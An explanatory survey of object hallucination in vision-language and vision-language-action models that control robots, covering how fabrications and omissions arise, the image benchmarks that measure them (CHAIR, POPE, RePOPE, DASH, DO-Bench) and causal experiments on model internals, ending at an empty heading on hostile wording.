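# Object hallucination in vision-language models as a source of unsafe robot actions

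## What object hallucination is and how a robot comes to act on it

Object hallucination is a mismatch between the objects an AI model reports, or acts on, and the objects actually in the scene. Researchers first measured it in software that captions photographs, where a mistake only produces a wrong sentence. The same kind of model now directs robots. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the knives in the dishwasher, but the kitchen has no dishwasher. The robot should report that and stop. A model that hallucinates will include a dishwasher in the plan anyway, and the robot may then leave the knives in an empty cabinet or press a bare wall where the buttons should be. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of robot planning, uses this example as an illustration. In its experiments, models only write goals, and no robot carries them out.

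### Fabrication, omission and their neighbours

Two kinds of model control such robots. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output robot motions directly from camera images and an instruction.

Either can go wrong in two ways. Fabrication means reporting or acting on an object that is absent, like the dishwasher. Omission means failing to report or take account of an object that is present and visible, such as a wine glass next to the knife block. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each and traces the two errors to different causes. A VLM answered no when asked whether an image of a person holding a spoon contained a spoon (omission), and yes when asked whether an image of a toilet contained a sink (fabrication).

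A fabrication gives a robot a target that isn't there, while an omission leaves an obstacle or hazard out of consideration. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual accuracy scores for combining the two kinds of error, because the total doesn't show which kind a model makes.

Object hallucination differs from related mistakes such as reporting the wrong colour, which still leaves the robot an object to grasp. The taxonomy in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes reporting a non-existent object from calling a cat a dog, counting one car as two, or describing a blue dress as red. *HalLoc* (2025) draws similar distinctions and divides position errors into two categories: wrongly placing a door at the left of the image is an attribute error, and wrongly placing a mirror above a sink is a relationship error.

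Wrong names are harder to classify. On a strict count, a model that calls a cat a dog has fabricated a dog and omitted a cat, even though there is an animal where the model reports one. It seems better to call this a naming error and keep "fabrication" for cases where nothing in the scene corresponds to the report. Not every study makes this distinction. In one of their tests, Chakraborty and colleagues renamed the bucket in the scene a "pail" and counted a hallucination whenever the model still called it a "bucket". The bucket was in the scene, but software that looks objects up by exact name would fail to find it under that name.

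Position errors are the hardest to distinguish from object hallucination once a robot acts on them. If the cup is on the shelf and the model reports it on the table, the model has not invented an object, but the gripper closes on empty air, just as it would for an invented cup.

### How the text comes apart from the image

A typical VLM consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder turns the picture into numerical features, and the projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted features together with the user's text and writes the answer. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2024) proposes that object errors can start in the encoder, if it misses or misreads a detail, or in the projector, if it fails to match good features with the right words.

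The language model's way of writing leaves room for a third. Si and colleagues write the process as

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), $v$ the image, $x$ the user's text, $y_{<t}$ everything the model has written so far, and $\theta$ the model's trained parameters. The model picks each word according to how probable it is given all three inputs. Nothing in the formula gives the image the last word. If toilets and sinks turned up together constantly in training, "sink" can be a probable word whenever a toilet is in view; researchers call such an expectation, when it comes from patterns in the training text, a language prior. An error can also feed on itself. Once the model has written "sink", the word joins $y_{<t}$, and a sentence about the taps becomes more likely.

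How much each part contributes to hallucination has to be determined by experiment, and probably depends on the task. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the picture with a correct written list of its objects. The language model inside one VLM then answered yes-or-no questions about the objects almost perfectly, which points to the encoder and projector as the source of the errors. But the planners in *HEAL*, which also worked from written lists, still named objects that were not on them. Evidently, language models find it easier to answer questions about a list than to decline a task because an object is missing from it.

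### Prompted and spontaneous fabrication

The user's words, the term $x$ in the formula, can name the absent object. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates errors in free description ("Describe this image in detail") from errors in answering a question about a named object ("Is there a traffic light in this image?"). In one example, a model shown a fruit shop that sells bananas correctly answered that the picture contained no apple or orange, but when asked to describe the picture, it put apples on the left of the display and oranges in the middle.

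The apples are a spontaneous fabrication because nobody mentioned them. In a prompted fabrication, a person first names the object. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, tested ten recent models and found that a question that assumes the object is present is worse than a yes-or-no question, which at least allows the answer "no". One of their pictures shows a newspaper and no magazine. A model may correctly answer that no magazine is present, then describe its position when asked where the magazine is.

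Robot instructions almost always presuppose that the objects they mention are there. "Put the knives in the dishwasher," for example, presupposes a dishwasher. An instruction that presupposes an object or condition the scene lacks has a false premise, and the robot should respond by abstaining, which means refusing, asking, or reporting that it has not found the target. Experimenters can easily create false premises, which is one reason most of the robot evidence concerns prompted fabrication. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), for instance, creates them for VLAs by replacing the object to move, or the place to put it, with something absent from the scene. Spontaneous fabrication is harder to test for because someone has to check every object the model mentions. Kaul and colleagues automated this check by having other language models read each description and judge, for each class of object, whether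 the description implied that one was present.

Results for one kind of hallucination may not hold for the other. In the models Kaul and colleagues tested, doing better on direct questions did not bring a matching improvement in free description, and performance on the two often moved in opposite directions. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may have weakened since. But a robot that handles instructions with false premises well could still list an object that isn't there when it inventories a room, and there would be no suspicious instruction to reveal the error.

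### Three jobs for the model in a robot

The effect of a false object depends on the model's role in the robot system. In a planner, the part that turns an instruction and a scene into a list of steps or goals, the false object enters as a word. In the *HEAL* pipeline, for example, a perception module converts the camera image into a written list of objects, each with its current state and possible states. A language model combines that list with the instruction and writes goals in a formal notation. Each goal assigns either a state to an object (lamp, on) or a relation to a pair of objects (knife, inside, dishwasher). Later modules turn the goals into actions and the actions into trajectories.

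A hallucinated object may enter a robot's plan in two ways. The perception module may list an object that is absent, or the goal-writing model may name one that is not on the list. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the second. When a model was given a floor, a shelf and a carton and told to put the books in the carton, it wrote goals for two books that did not exist and gave them identification numbers in the simulator's format.

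A program that compares the goals with the list could catch those books with little computation. It would not catch them if the perception module had wrongly listed them, and it would wrongly reject the bucket if the list had it as a pail. It would also pass a plan in which every object is real but the action is wrong. For example, a model in the same study set the goal of turning on the shower when it was told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one. A false object that passes this check may still cause a failure in motion planning, because a trajectory needs a location. If no module can supply one for the dishwasher, the plan should fail before the robot moves. Omissions are less likely to cause such a failure, because a glass missing from the list has no goal attached to it and no later step will check for it.

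When the VLM works as a detector, the program asks for an object and the model itself returns a point on the image, which other software can use as a place to grasp. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sells access to a VLM for robots that does this. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) compare the model with its predecessor, ER 1.5, on a picture of assorted tools. ER 1.5 pointed to a wheelbarrow that was not there and missed the scissors that were. The newer version found the scissors and gave no point for the wheelbarrow or for a drill that was also absent. The company chose this single picture to advertise an upgrade, so it illustrates the two errors but doesn't show how often they occur.

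A false point is hard to detect because every point on an image shows some surface. A depth camera aimed at the supposed wheelbarrow would return a valid distance to the workbench. A depth check therefore catches points that are out of reach, but not reachable points on the wrong object. After that, the robot can detect the error only if its gripper registers that it has closed on nothing or a second look shows that the step failed.

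A VLA turns camera images and an instruction into motion, so the false object may never appear as a word or a point. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines a test that swaps the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five VLAs closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood during training, although the other object was now there. For some models, the familiar scene determined the motion and the wording had little effect. Models in the π family did respond to a changed instruction, but they reached for the place where the newly named object had stood during training. These are strictly position errors, since the requested object was still in the scene, but a policy that retrieves a place from a name would probably do the same if the object were gone.

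A program also has less to check in the output of a plain VLA, which contains no object names to compare with a list. The robot may even keep moving after a failed grasp and take the empty gripper to the destination, which *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls state hallucination. Limits on force and speed, a person with a stop button, or another model watching can still stop the robot, but these are all outside the VLA.

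### How current systems combine them

Recent robots often use a VLM to direct a VLA. In the system that Google DeepMind (2025) described, the VLM plans the task and gives the VLA an instruction in ordinary language for each step. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the same division of labour in the system's successor of July 2026, where a VLM named ER 2 plans, coordinates with the VLA and tracks progress. In this arrangement, a spontaneous hallucination by the planner can become a false premise in the VLA's instruction. If the planner hallucinates a dishwasher and writes "open the dishwasher", the VLA receives the same instruction that a careless person might have given.

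The upper model is also meant to catch errors. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), it follows the video feed, looks for failures such as spills and slips, and halts a humanoid when a person comes near. Parada adds that the company now tests whether the model can predict that a task is impossible and ask a human for help, as the robot in the kitchen scene would need to do. But the monitoring is far from reliable. When ER 2 had to place video frames in one of five bands of task progress, it chose correctly 57.4% of the time. The same model writes the plan and checks the work, so a misreading of the scene could spoil both. *When AI enters the physical world, safety gets real* (AlphaGalileo, 2026), a press release on a survey of robot security, reports the survey's similar conclusion that no single filter is enough and that protection has to cover the whole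 path from sensor to movement.

Such systems have been tried in factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest VLA on 10 November 2026. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, an ER model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and the pair succeeded 96% of the time. The report notes that the company did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the task took. The success rate also doesn't distinguish a missed bracket from a dropped one. A production line is less likely than a home to expose object hallucination, because the parts a robot has to fetch are normally in their bins, whereas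 people at home ask for things that have been moved or used up, or that they never owned.

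## Image tests that count invented and missed objects

Most figures on how often VLMs invent or miss objects come from still photographs, because these are easy to score. Annotators have already listed what each picture contains, so a researcher only has to compare the model's answer with the list. The pictures usually come from MSCOCO (or COCO), a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined objects of 80 kinds, such as cups, chairs and people.

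### Counting objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It has two versions, one per object and one per caption:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

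Suppose a caption mentions a cup, a bowl, a spoon, an oven and a sink, but the kitchen in the photograph has no sink. One of the five objects is absent, so CHAIR$_i$ is 0.2. CHAIR$_s$ counts the whole caption as one failure.

Software maps each word to one of the 80 kinds ("player" becomes "person") and checks for the object in a list that combines the annotators' outlines with captions people wrote for the same photograph. Both are necessary because COCO outlines only dining tables, whereas people also write "table" for a coffee table. The software ignores words outside the 80 kinds, so an invented dishwasher wouldn't change the score, because COCO has no category for dishwashers.

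The captioning models of 2018 named an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. Omissions don't affect CHAIR, so a caption that names one object correctly and leaves out everything else gets a perfect score. Rohrbach and colleagues accepted this because a caption is a summary, but a robot listing obstacles needs the full list. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore reports CHAIR alongside recall, the share of the objects in the picture that the caption mentions.

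CHAIR scores also depend heavily on how much the model writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the open model LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The descriptions were about 40% longer, and the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR, with a prompt for detailed descriptions. CHAIR scores from different papers are comparable only if the prompts and length limits match.

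### Yes-or-no questions about named objects

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid this sensitivity to wording. The model answers questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 photographs. Each photograph has six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

POPE has three versions, which differ only in how the absent objects are chosen:

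- Random: any of the 80 kinds that the photograph lacks.
- Popular: the kinds that are most frequent in the whole collection but missing from this photograph.
- Adversarial: the missing kinds that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph. For a desk with a laptop and a keyboard, this might be a mouse.

Take a smaller test with 50 present and 50 absent objects:

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
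|---|---|---|
| Object present | 45 | 5 (omissions) |
| Object absent | 10 (fabrications) | 40 |

The four usual scores follow from the table:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{45+40}{100} = 85\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{45}{45+10} \approx 82\%$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{45}{50} = 90\% \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} \approx 86\%$$

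The model missed 10% of the objects that were present, which is a recall of 90%. It also invented objects, and 18% of its yes answers were false, which is a precision of 82%. Accuracy and F1 each combine both kinds of error into one number.

Precision, however, depends on the share of questions that concern absent objects, which POPE fixes at half. Suppose a robot uses the same model to go through a checklist of 80 objects in a room that contains five of them. On average, the model will correctly report 4.5 objects and invent 15, so precision falls to 23% although the model is no worse. The false-yes rate, here 10 out of 50, or 20%, is a better figure to carry over from a test to a robot. Many papers give its complement, the true negative rate (80%).

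F1, Li and colleagues' main score, can also make a useless model look better than it is. One of the five models they tested, MultiModal-GPT, answered yes to every question in the popular and adversarial versions and still got an F1 of 67%. The best model, InstructBLIP, was 88.7% accurate on the random version, 81.4% on the popular and 74.4% on the adversarial. Its recall hardly changed, so nearly all of the decline came from inventing objects.

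The models' yes-or-no answers matched their captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 objects, and only five of those appeared in its captions. This is some evidence that yes-or-no questions measure more than a habit of answering one way, although Kaul and colleagues later found that progress on direct questions did not carry over to free description. Robotics researchers have since adapted both CHAIR and POPE to robot plans.

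### Errors in the answer key

POPE uses COCO's labels, including the annotators' mistakes. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs. Of the objects that POPE counts as present, 9.3% were absent and another 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, for instance, and parsley as broccoli. The "absent" labels were better, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous.

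These labeling mistakes had made models look worse at finding objects than they were. With corrected labels, the recall of one open model, Ovis2-4B, rose from 86.3% to 95.3%. The mistakes had also hidden fabrications, because a model that agreed there was a motorcycle was marked correct. On the random version, the number of false yes answers nearly doubled for most models after the correction. InternVL2.5-26B, which had the best average F1 before the correction, fell to tenth out of 17 models.

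Neuhaus and Hein's percentages also imply a limit on any POPE score. A flawless observer would lose a point for every wrong label and might or might not lose one for each ambiguous label. The table compares the resulting range with some of the newest POPE scores, which *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reported in November 2026 for small open models.

| Absent objects | Accuracy of a flawless observer | Qwen3-VL-2B | DeepEyes-7B, without zooming |
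|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88–95% | 92.1% | 89.5% |
| Popular | 85–94% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| Adversarial | 84–94% | 87.6% | 87.3% |

Every score is already inside the range, so POPE with its original labels is saturated for practical purposes and can no longer be used to distinguish good models from better ones. The models may still fail some clear questions and gain points on ambiguous ones. Correcting the labels helps only a little, as Neuhaus and Hein report that many models then exceed 90% on both present and absent objects.

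### Absent objects that are harder to reject

A high POPE score may also mean that the questions were easy because the absent objects were unlikely in the scene, such as a horse at a tennis match. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, He, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested absent objects that fit the scene by erasing objects from photographs with image-editing software. They discarded pictures in which traces of the object remained, which left 5,504 pairs of original and edited photographs. A model passed a pair only if it answered yes for the original and no for the edited copy.

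LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised 99.8% of the objects in the original images but passed only 39.2% of the pairs, so in about 61% of them it still reported an object after it was removed. Household appliances were especially hard. LLaVA-1.5-7B passed 12.5% of those pairs, and no model passed more than 55.3%.

Monkey-Chat had the best overall result, 68.2%, but it was also more likely to answer no. It missed 14% of the objects in the original photographs and 29% of those in the kitchen category, which includes cups, knives and wine glasses. A robot builder who chose Monkey-Chat based on this test would get fewer invented objects but many more missed ones.

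Models may be responding to faint marks left by the editing. Wang and colleagues tested this on their own edited images and found no significant correlation between the strength of such marks and false yes answers in any of ten models. According to *HII-DPO* (2026), models of various sizes also mention removed objects when describing images freely, if the object fits the scene, such as a sink in a kitchen. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, masked objects in images the models had been trained on to find out how training affects the error.

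All of these tests start with a photograph and then choose an object. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, started with the name of an object and searched a web-scale image collection for real pictures that lacked it but made a VLM say yes. For each object, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead a VLM. One variant of the method searched with these descriptions directly. The other turned them into artificial images and adjusted each image to make this sum as small as possible:

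$$-\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{yes}) \; - \; \log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object})\bigr)$$

The first term is small when the VLM is likely to answer yes, and the second is small when a separate object detector does not find the object. The second term keeps the process from adding the object to the image. The program then retrieved real pictures resembling the artificial ones, kept those where the VLM answered yes and the detector did not find the object, and searched for more pictures like them to see whether the error repeated.

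The search covered 380 kinds of object and three VLMs, and found more than 950,000 pictures in over 19,000 groups. Some of the errors make sense, such as seeing a dam in a natural waterfall, but others have no obvious explanation, such as seeing a dam in cartoon frogs or a sausage in baobab trees. People checked 3,800 of the pictures and found that 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous.

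The program searched billions of pictures for failures, so the large total can't be read as an error rate. On average, the pictures found with the three original VLMs misled the newer models Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL only 18% and 11% of the time. Augustin and colleagues then tested other models on 1,341 pictures that had misled both of these model families. PaliGemma2-3B correctly rejected 97.3% of the absent objects in POPE but only 40.9% of those in the selected pictures. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the four models in the main comparison, rejected 76.7%. A robot in an ordinary kitchen would encounter such pictures less often than this test suggests, but the result shows that near-perfect rejection on POPE depends on POPE's choice of pictures.

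### Questions that take the object for granted

*Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024) introduces HALLUCINOGEN, a test whose questions presuppose that an object is in the image, as most robot instructions presuppose that an object is in the scene. A model must locate the object, describe its surroundings, or imagine the scene without it. Half of the test covers everyday objects in 3,000 COCO image-object pairs, and the other half covers diseases in chest X-rays.

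On everyday objects, indirect questions lowered the accuracy of all four models in the main comparison. Qwen2-VL fell from 87.3% to 69.1%, and mPLUG-Owl2 from 88.2% to 59.1%. Adding an instruction to answer "no" if the object was absent changed the scores by only about a point.

These averages overstate the problem for a robot told to fetch something, because the closest request to that job is to locate the object, and Qwen2-VL scored 81.3% on those requests. LLaVA-1.5 did better when locating objects (82.2%) than when answering direct questions (74.5%). The worst results came from the imagined removals, where Qwen2-VL was close to guessing at 51.2%. Those scores are also less certain, because the software looked for words such as "no" and "not" and could count "there would be no car" as a denial that the picture contains a car. Seth and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the replies, and the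 results generally agreed.

The models are old by now, but the newer ones in *PVFH-Bench* had the same weakness with questions about location.

### Tracing an error to its source

A wrong answer on POPE doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the object or the text overrode the visual information. *DO-Bench*, from April 2026, separates these causes by changing one factor at a time. Wang and colleagues generated 124 scenes, each with an out-of-place object, and erased another object that would normally belong there.

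For the object present in the picture, they left the picture unchanged and put a false statement before the question, saying that the user suspected, believed or was certain that the object was not there. If the model then abandons a correct answer, the misleading text caused the error. In a separate step, they removed the false statement and cropped the picture, first to the object and its neighbours and then to the object alone. If the model now finds an object it had missed, it had failed to pick that object out of the full scene. A parallel series of prompts tested the erased objects.

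The comparison includes three closed models from leading companies, whose makers have since released newer ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is a large open model.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Objects missed in cropped views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 88.5% | 90.5% | 92.5% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 97.6% | 80.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 95.2% | 82.0% | 11.3% |
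| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3% | 97.4% | 60.1% | 19.0% |

The closed models have similar accuracies but make different errors. GPT-5.2's yes answers were nearly always right, while Gemini missed fewer objects and invented more. Recall was low in a test where half of the questions about present objects came with a false claim that the object was absent. The last column is a fairer measure of how well the models recognize objects, since those questions had no misleading text. GPT-5.2 still missed one object in eight when the picture showed little else. The objects were deliberately odd for their scenes and came from an image generator, so the miss rate is probably lower for ordinary objects, such as a cup on a table.

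It is less clear whether the test identifies the cause. A model that changes its answer after "I am certain there is no cup" may be deferring to the user rather than relying on a language prior learned in training. The prompt also pushes the model to deny that an object is present, whereas an instruction to a robot usually implies that it is. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on 50 real photographs and found the same trends.

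### From photographs to a robot's camera

None of these tests uses pictures from a robot's camera. People take photographs to show something, so the subject tends to be in view, upright and in focus. A robot's camera may point down at a crowded counter, or show a cup half hidden behind the robot's moving arm.

Clutter is the condition with the most evidence. In *DO-Bench*, most models missed fewer objects when more of the surroundings were cropped out, which suggests that clutter by itself causes omissions. A robot can get the same benefit by moving its camera closer, but a closer view can lead to other errors. DeepEyes-7B can enlarge part of an image before it answers. In Ding and Zhang's tests, this raised its accuracy on small details in large photographs from 78.0% to 89.0%, but lowered its accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE from 87.3% to 81.8%. Ding and Zhang observe that models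 tend to miss small objects in the whole image and to report absent objects in a zoomed view. Some of the drop on POPE may instead come from unanswered questions, which they counted as wrong.

Partial occlusion is harder to judge because human labels are weakest there. The objects that Neuhaus and Hein found missing from COCO's lists included people behind glass, chairs hidden by a tennis player and a strip of carrot in coleslaw. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a similar problem in Pascal VOC, another standard image collection, where most label errors were objects that nobody had marked, many of them small. These tests may therefore count a half-hidden object as invented even when a model reports it correctly. None of the tests systematically varies viewing angle or motion blur. Odd angles and blur both remove visual detail, so they would probably increase errors,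 but these photographs can't show by how much.

There is even less evidence on missed objects. CHAIR does not measure them, and DASH was built to find false "yes" answers. HALLUCINOGEN's accuracy figure combines missed and invented objects. POPE's recall measures missed objects, but nearly a quarter of the labels used to calculate it are wrong or ambiguous. The removed-object test and *DO-Bench* give usable figures, and both show that a model that rarely invents objects can still miss many.

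Even those figures count only objects that the question names. A robot also has to notice objects that nobody mentioned, such as a wine glass. Of these measures, only the recall of a free description comes close to testing that.

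## Experiments on why models invent or miss objects

Error rates don't show why a model reported a sink in a picture without one, so researchers change one thing, such as the picture, the question or a part of the model, and check whether the answer changes. Comparing correct answers with wrong ones is easier, but it gives only a correlation. Experiments on a model's internal signals require access to its parameters, so the ones below all use open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Many VLAs are built on a VLM of about that size or smaller, so the results may apply better to robots than to the leading closed models.

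### The encoder, the projector and the language model

Jing and colleagues tested the three parts of LLaVA-1.5 separately. Given a written list of objects, the language model answered almost perfectly, partly because of LLaVA's training. It scored 100% on the random split of POPE, while Vicuna-7B, the same model before that training, scored 92.7%.

LLaVA's encoder, CLIP, can also work alone, because OpenAI trained it to match pictures with captions. Jing and colleagues gave it sentences such as "There is a chair in the image", some of which named absent objects. CLIP matched them correctly 83.3% of the time on POPE's random setting. The researchers take this as evidence that errors begin in the encoder. But the complete 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 91.3%, so the encoder's features must contain information that the matching score doesn't use.

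To find out whether the projector loses information, Jing and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features before and after it. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 72.0% to 70.8%. The converted features were very different from the language model's features for matching captions, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.06 (1 would mean they point in the same direction). The researchers suspect that this mismatch causes hallucination, but when they trained a projector to reduce the mismatch, LLaVA-7B gained only about one point on random POPE and lost half a point on the adversarial version. The mismatch is therefore probably a minor cause of object errors.

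Ren, Yu and colleagues (*NoLan*, 2026) attribute object hallucination to the language model instead. They checked whether CLIP's matching score gave the right answer to the random POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. It did for 83.0% of them, with a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. They conclude that the encoder usually detects the object and the language prior then overrides that detection.

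Those three figures don't support the conclusion. Let $p$ be the share of the questions that concerned a present object. CLIP missed 1.7% of these objects, and the precision implies a number of false yes answers equal to $0.191p$. So

$$0.830 = 1 - 0.017p - 0.191p, \qquad p \approx 0.82$$

About 82% of LLaVA's errors were omissions. A program that always answered yes would have scored 82%, almost as well as CLIP, LLaVA's encoder. The same calculation shows that CLIP accepted about 85% of the absent objects. When LLaVA invented an object, CLIP was usually wrong too.

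Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's word probabilities with and without the picture. The two sets differed less when the answer was wrong (a divergence of 0.46) than when it was right (1.20). In one example, the picture showed Snow White with six dwarfs, but the model wrote that there were seven whether or not it received the picture. This correlation can't show whether the cause is a strong language prior or weak vision, because a picture in which the model detects little would also have little effect on its words.

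### Objects reported because of their usual companions

The correlation between invented objects and their usual companions is well established. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that captions with invented objects tend to combine things that often appear together. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) measured how these companions affect answers to direct questions. For each kind of object, GPT-4 proposed likely companions, such as a feeder for a bird. A detector then ranked photographs without birds by how clearly they showed a feeder, and the researchers asked VLMs whether there was a bird in each of the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked photographs. They repeated the procedure with photographs that did contain the object to measure how often the models missed it. The table gives averages over COCO's objects.

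| Model | False yes, companion present | False yes, companion absent | Object found, companion present | Object found, companion absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8% | 0.3% | 96.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.5% | 1.8% | 95.3% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 18.1% | 3.8% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 95.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 1.4% | 88.0% | 67.6% |

Models invented an object roughly five to twenty times as often when the things that usually appear with it were in view. They also missed 10 to 20 more objects in every hundred when an object's usual companions were absent. A kitchen robot would face both problems. It could report a dishwasher that isn't there because it sees a sink and a row of cabinets, or miss a knife on a sofa because the surroundings that help a model recognise a knife are absent.

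The table overstates the typical effect, because Hosseini and colleagues report only the most misleading companion for each object. Photographs with and without a feeder also differ in other ways. To get firmer evidence, the researchers used object outlines to delete the matching parts of each picture before the encoder processed it. Three open models still reported the deleted object in 35% to 40% of COCO pictures with the companion and in 15% to 16% of those without it. Models don't normally receive pictures with holes, and the shape of a hole may reveal the object, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. The photographs that He and colleagues edited had no such holes, and LLaVA-1.5-7B still reported most of the erased objects.

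The vision encoder also learns which objects usually appear together, although co-occurrence is often treated as a language prior. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on an encoder's features, without a language model. The classifiers recognised objects less often when the objects that usually appear with them were absent. The drop was about six points, similar to that of the complete Qwen2-VL. A language prior acting alone is easier to see when the image is entirely black. In those trials, Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 reported the object 4% to 7% of the time, and LLaVA-v1.6 never did. Warning the models that co-occurring objects can mislead them did not remove the co-occurrence effect.

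### Two pathways inside the model

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the parts of the language model that produce false yes answers. They used a method called activation patching on five open models, with 1,000 adversarial POPE questions for each:

1. Run the model normally and store the output of every component. Each layer has two, an attention block and a block that processes each position separately.
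2. Run it again with enough random noise in the image features to reduce its accuracy to about 50%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one component's stored output.

The effect of a component is

$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{restored}} - \Delta_{\text{noisy}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. A large positive effect means that the component carries information from the picture that favours the correct answer.

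In each model, 26 to 48 components had clearly different effects on correct answers and on fabrications. Liu and colleagues call the components with larger effects on correct answers the grounding pathway. Most of these are in the middle and late layers. The rest form the hallucination pathway, which is concentrated in early layers and at both ends of the network.

This sorting is based only on correlation, so the researchers tested it by intervention. Scaling down the outputs of the hallucination pathway, typically to a quarter or half of their original size, reduced false yes answers by 40% to 76% on 400 new questions. Scaling down randomly chosen components did not help, and switching off the grounding pathway left every model doing no better than guessing. This is the best causal evidence so far that particular components contribute to fabrication.

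The reductions are small in absolute terms. LLaVA-v1.6's 40% reduction was a fall from 5.0% to 3.0%, or at most eight answers. Accuracy also fell by up to two points. Fewer false yes answers should raise accuracy, so wherever accuracy fell, the model must have missed more of the objects that were present.

When a model invented an object, restoring a grounding component usually pushed the model's answer towards that object. Liu and colleagues infer that the visual evidence was present but the model's expectations had redirected it. However, restoring part of a run that ended in a wrong answer would tend to bring back that answer, whatever had caused the error. If the encoder had already represented a toilet as a sink, a pathway that passed on the encoder's features unchanged would produce the same result.

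The intervention also reduced errors about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three of the five models. In a robot, invented objects and some position errors may therefore have the same cause.

### Several objects in one question

A robot planning a task usually needs a list of objects. In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Chen, Ma and colleagues drew boxes around five objects in a photograph and had models choose a name for each from 50 options. On new photographs with a random mix of objects, LLaVA-34B named 51.7% of the objects correctly when asked about them one at a time and 29.3% when asked about all five at once.

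The researchers then tested whether earlier answers were influencing later ones. The first four boxes contained objects of one kind, the fifth contained something else, and the researchers filled in the first four answers correctly. LLaVA models then named the fifth object correctly almost 0% of the time, compared with 23% when it was the only object in the question. They nearly always repeated the name of the first four objects. Because the researchers controlled the order and the earlier answers, the experiment is an intervention, and it shows that the text overrode the picture.

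Strictly speaking, these are naming errors, since every box contained an object. But a robot that made this error would record four apples and an orange as five apples, and a later request for the orange would fail.

GPT-4o, the best model of the time, did not have this problem. It scored 63.3% on all five objects together and 63.5% on single objects. No one seems to have repeated the test on newer models. The nearest evidence is from *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested 29 models on sets of two to ten pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 63.1%, and the average was 36.1%. Models often recognised that an object with a certain attribute was somewhere in the set but chose the wrong picture, which would matter for a robot with several cameras. The test also covers counting and position, so its totals don't show how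 much of the difficulty comes from handling many objects.

### Insistent and hostile wording

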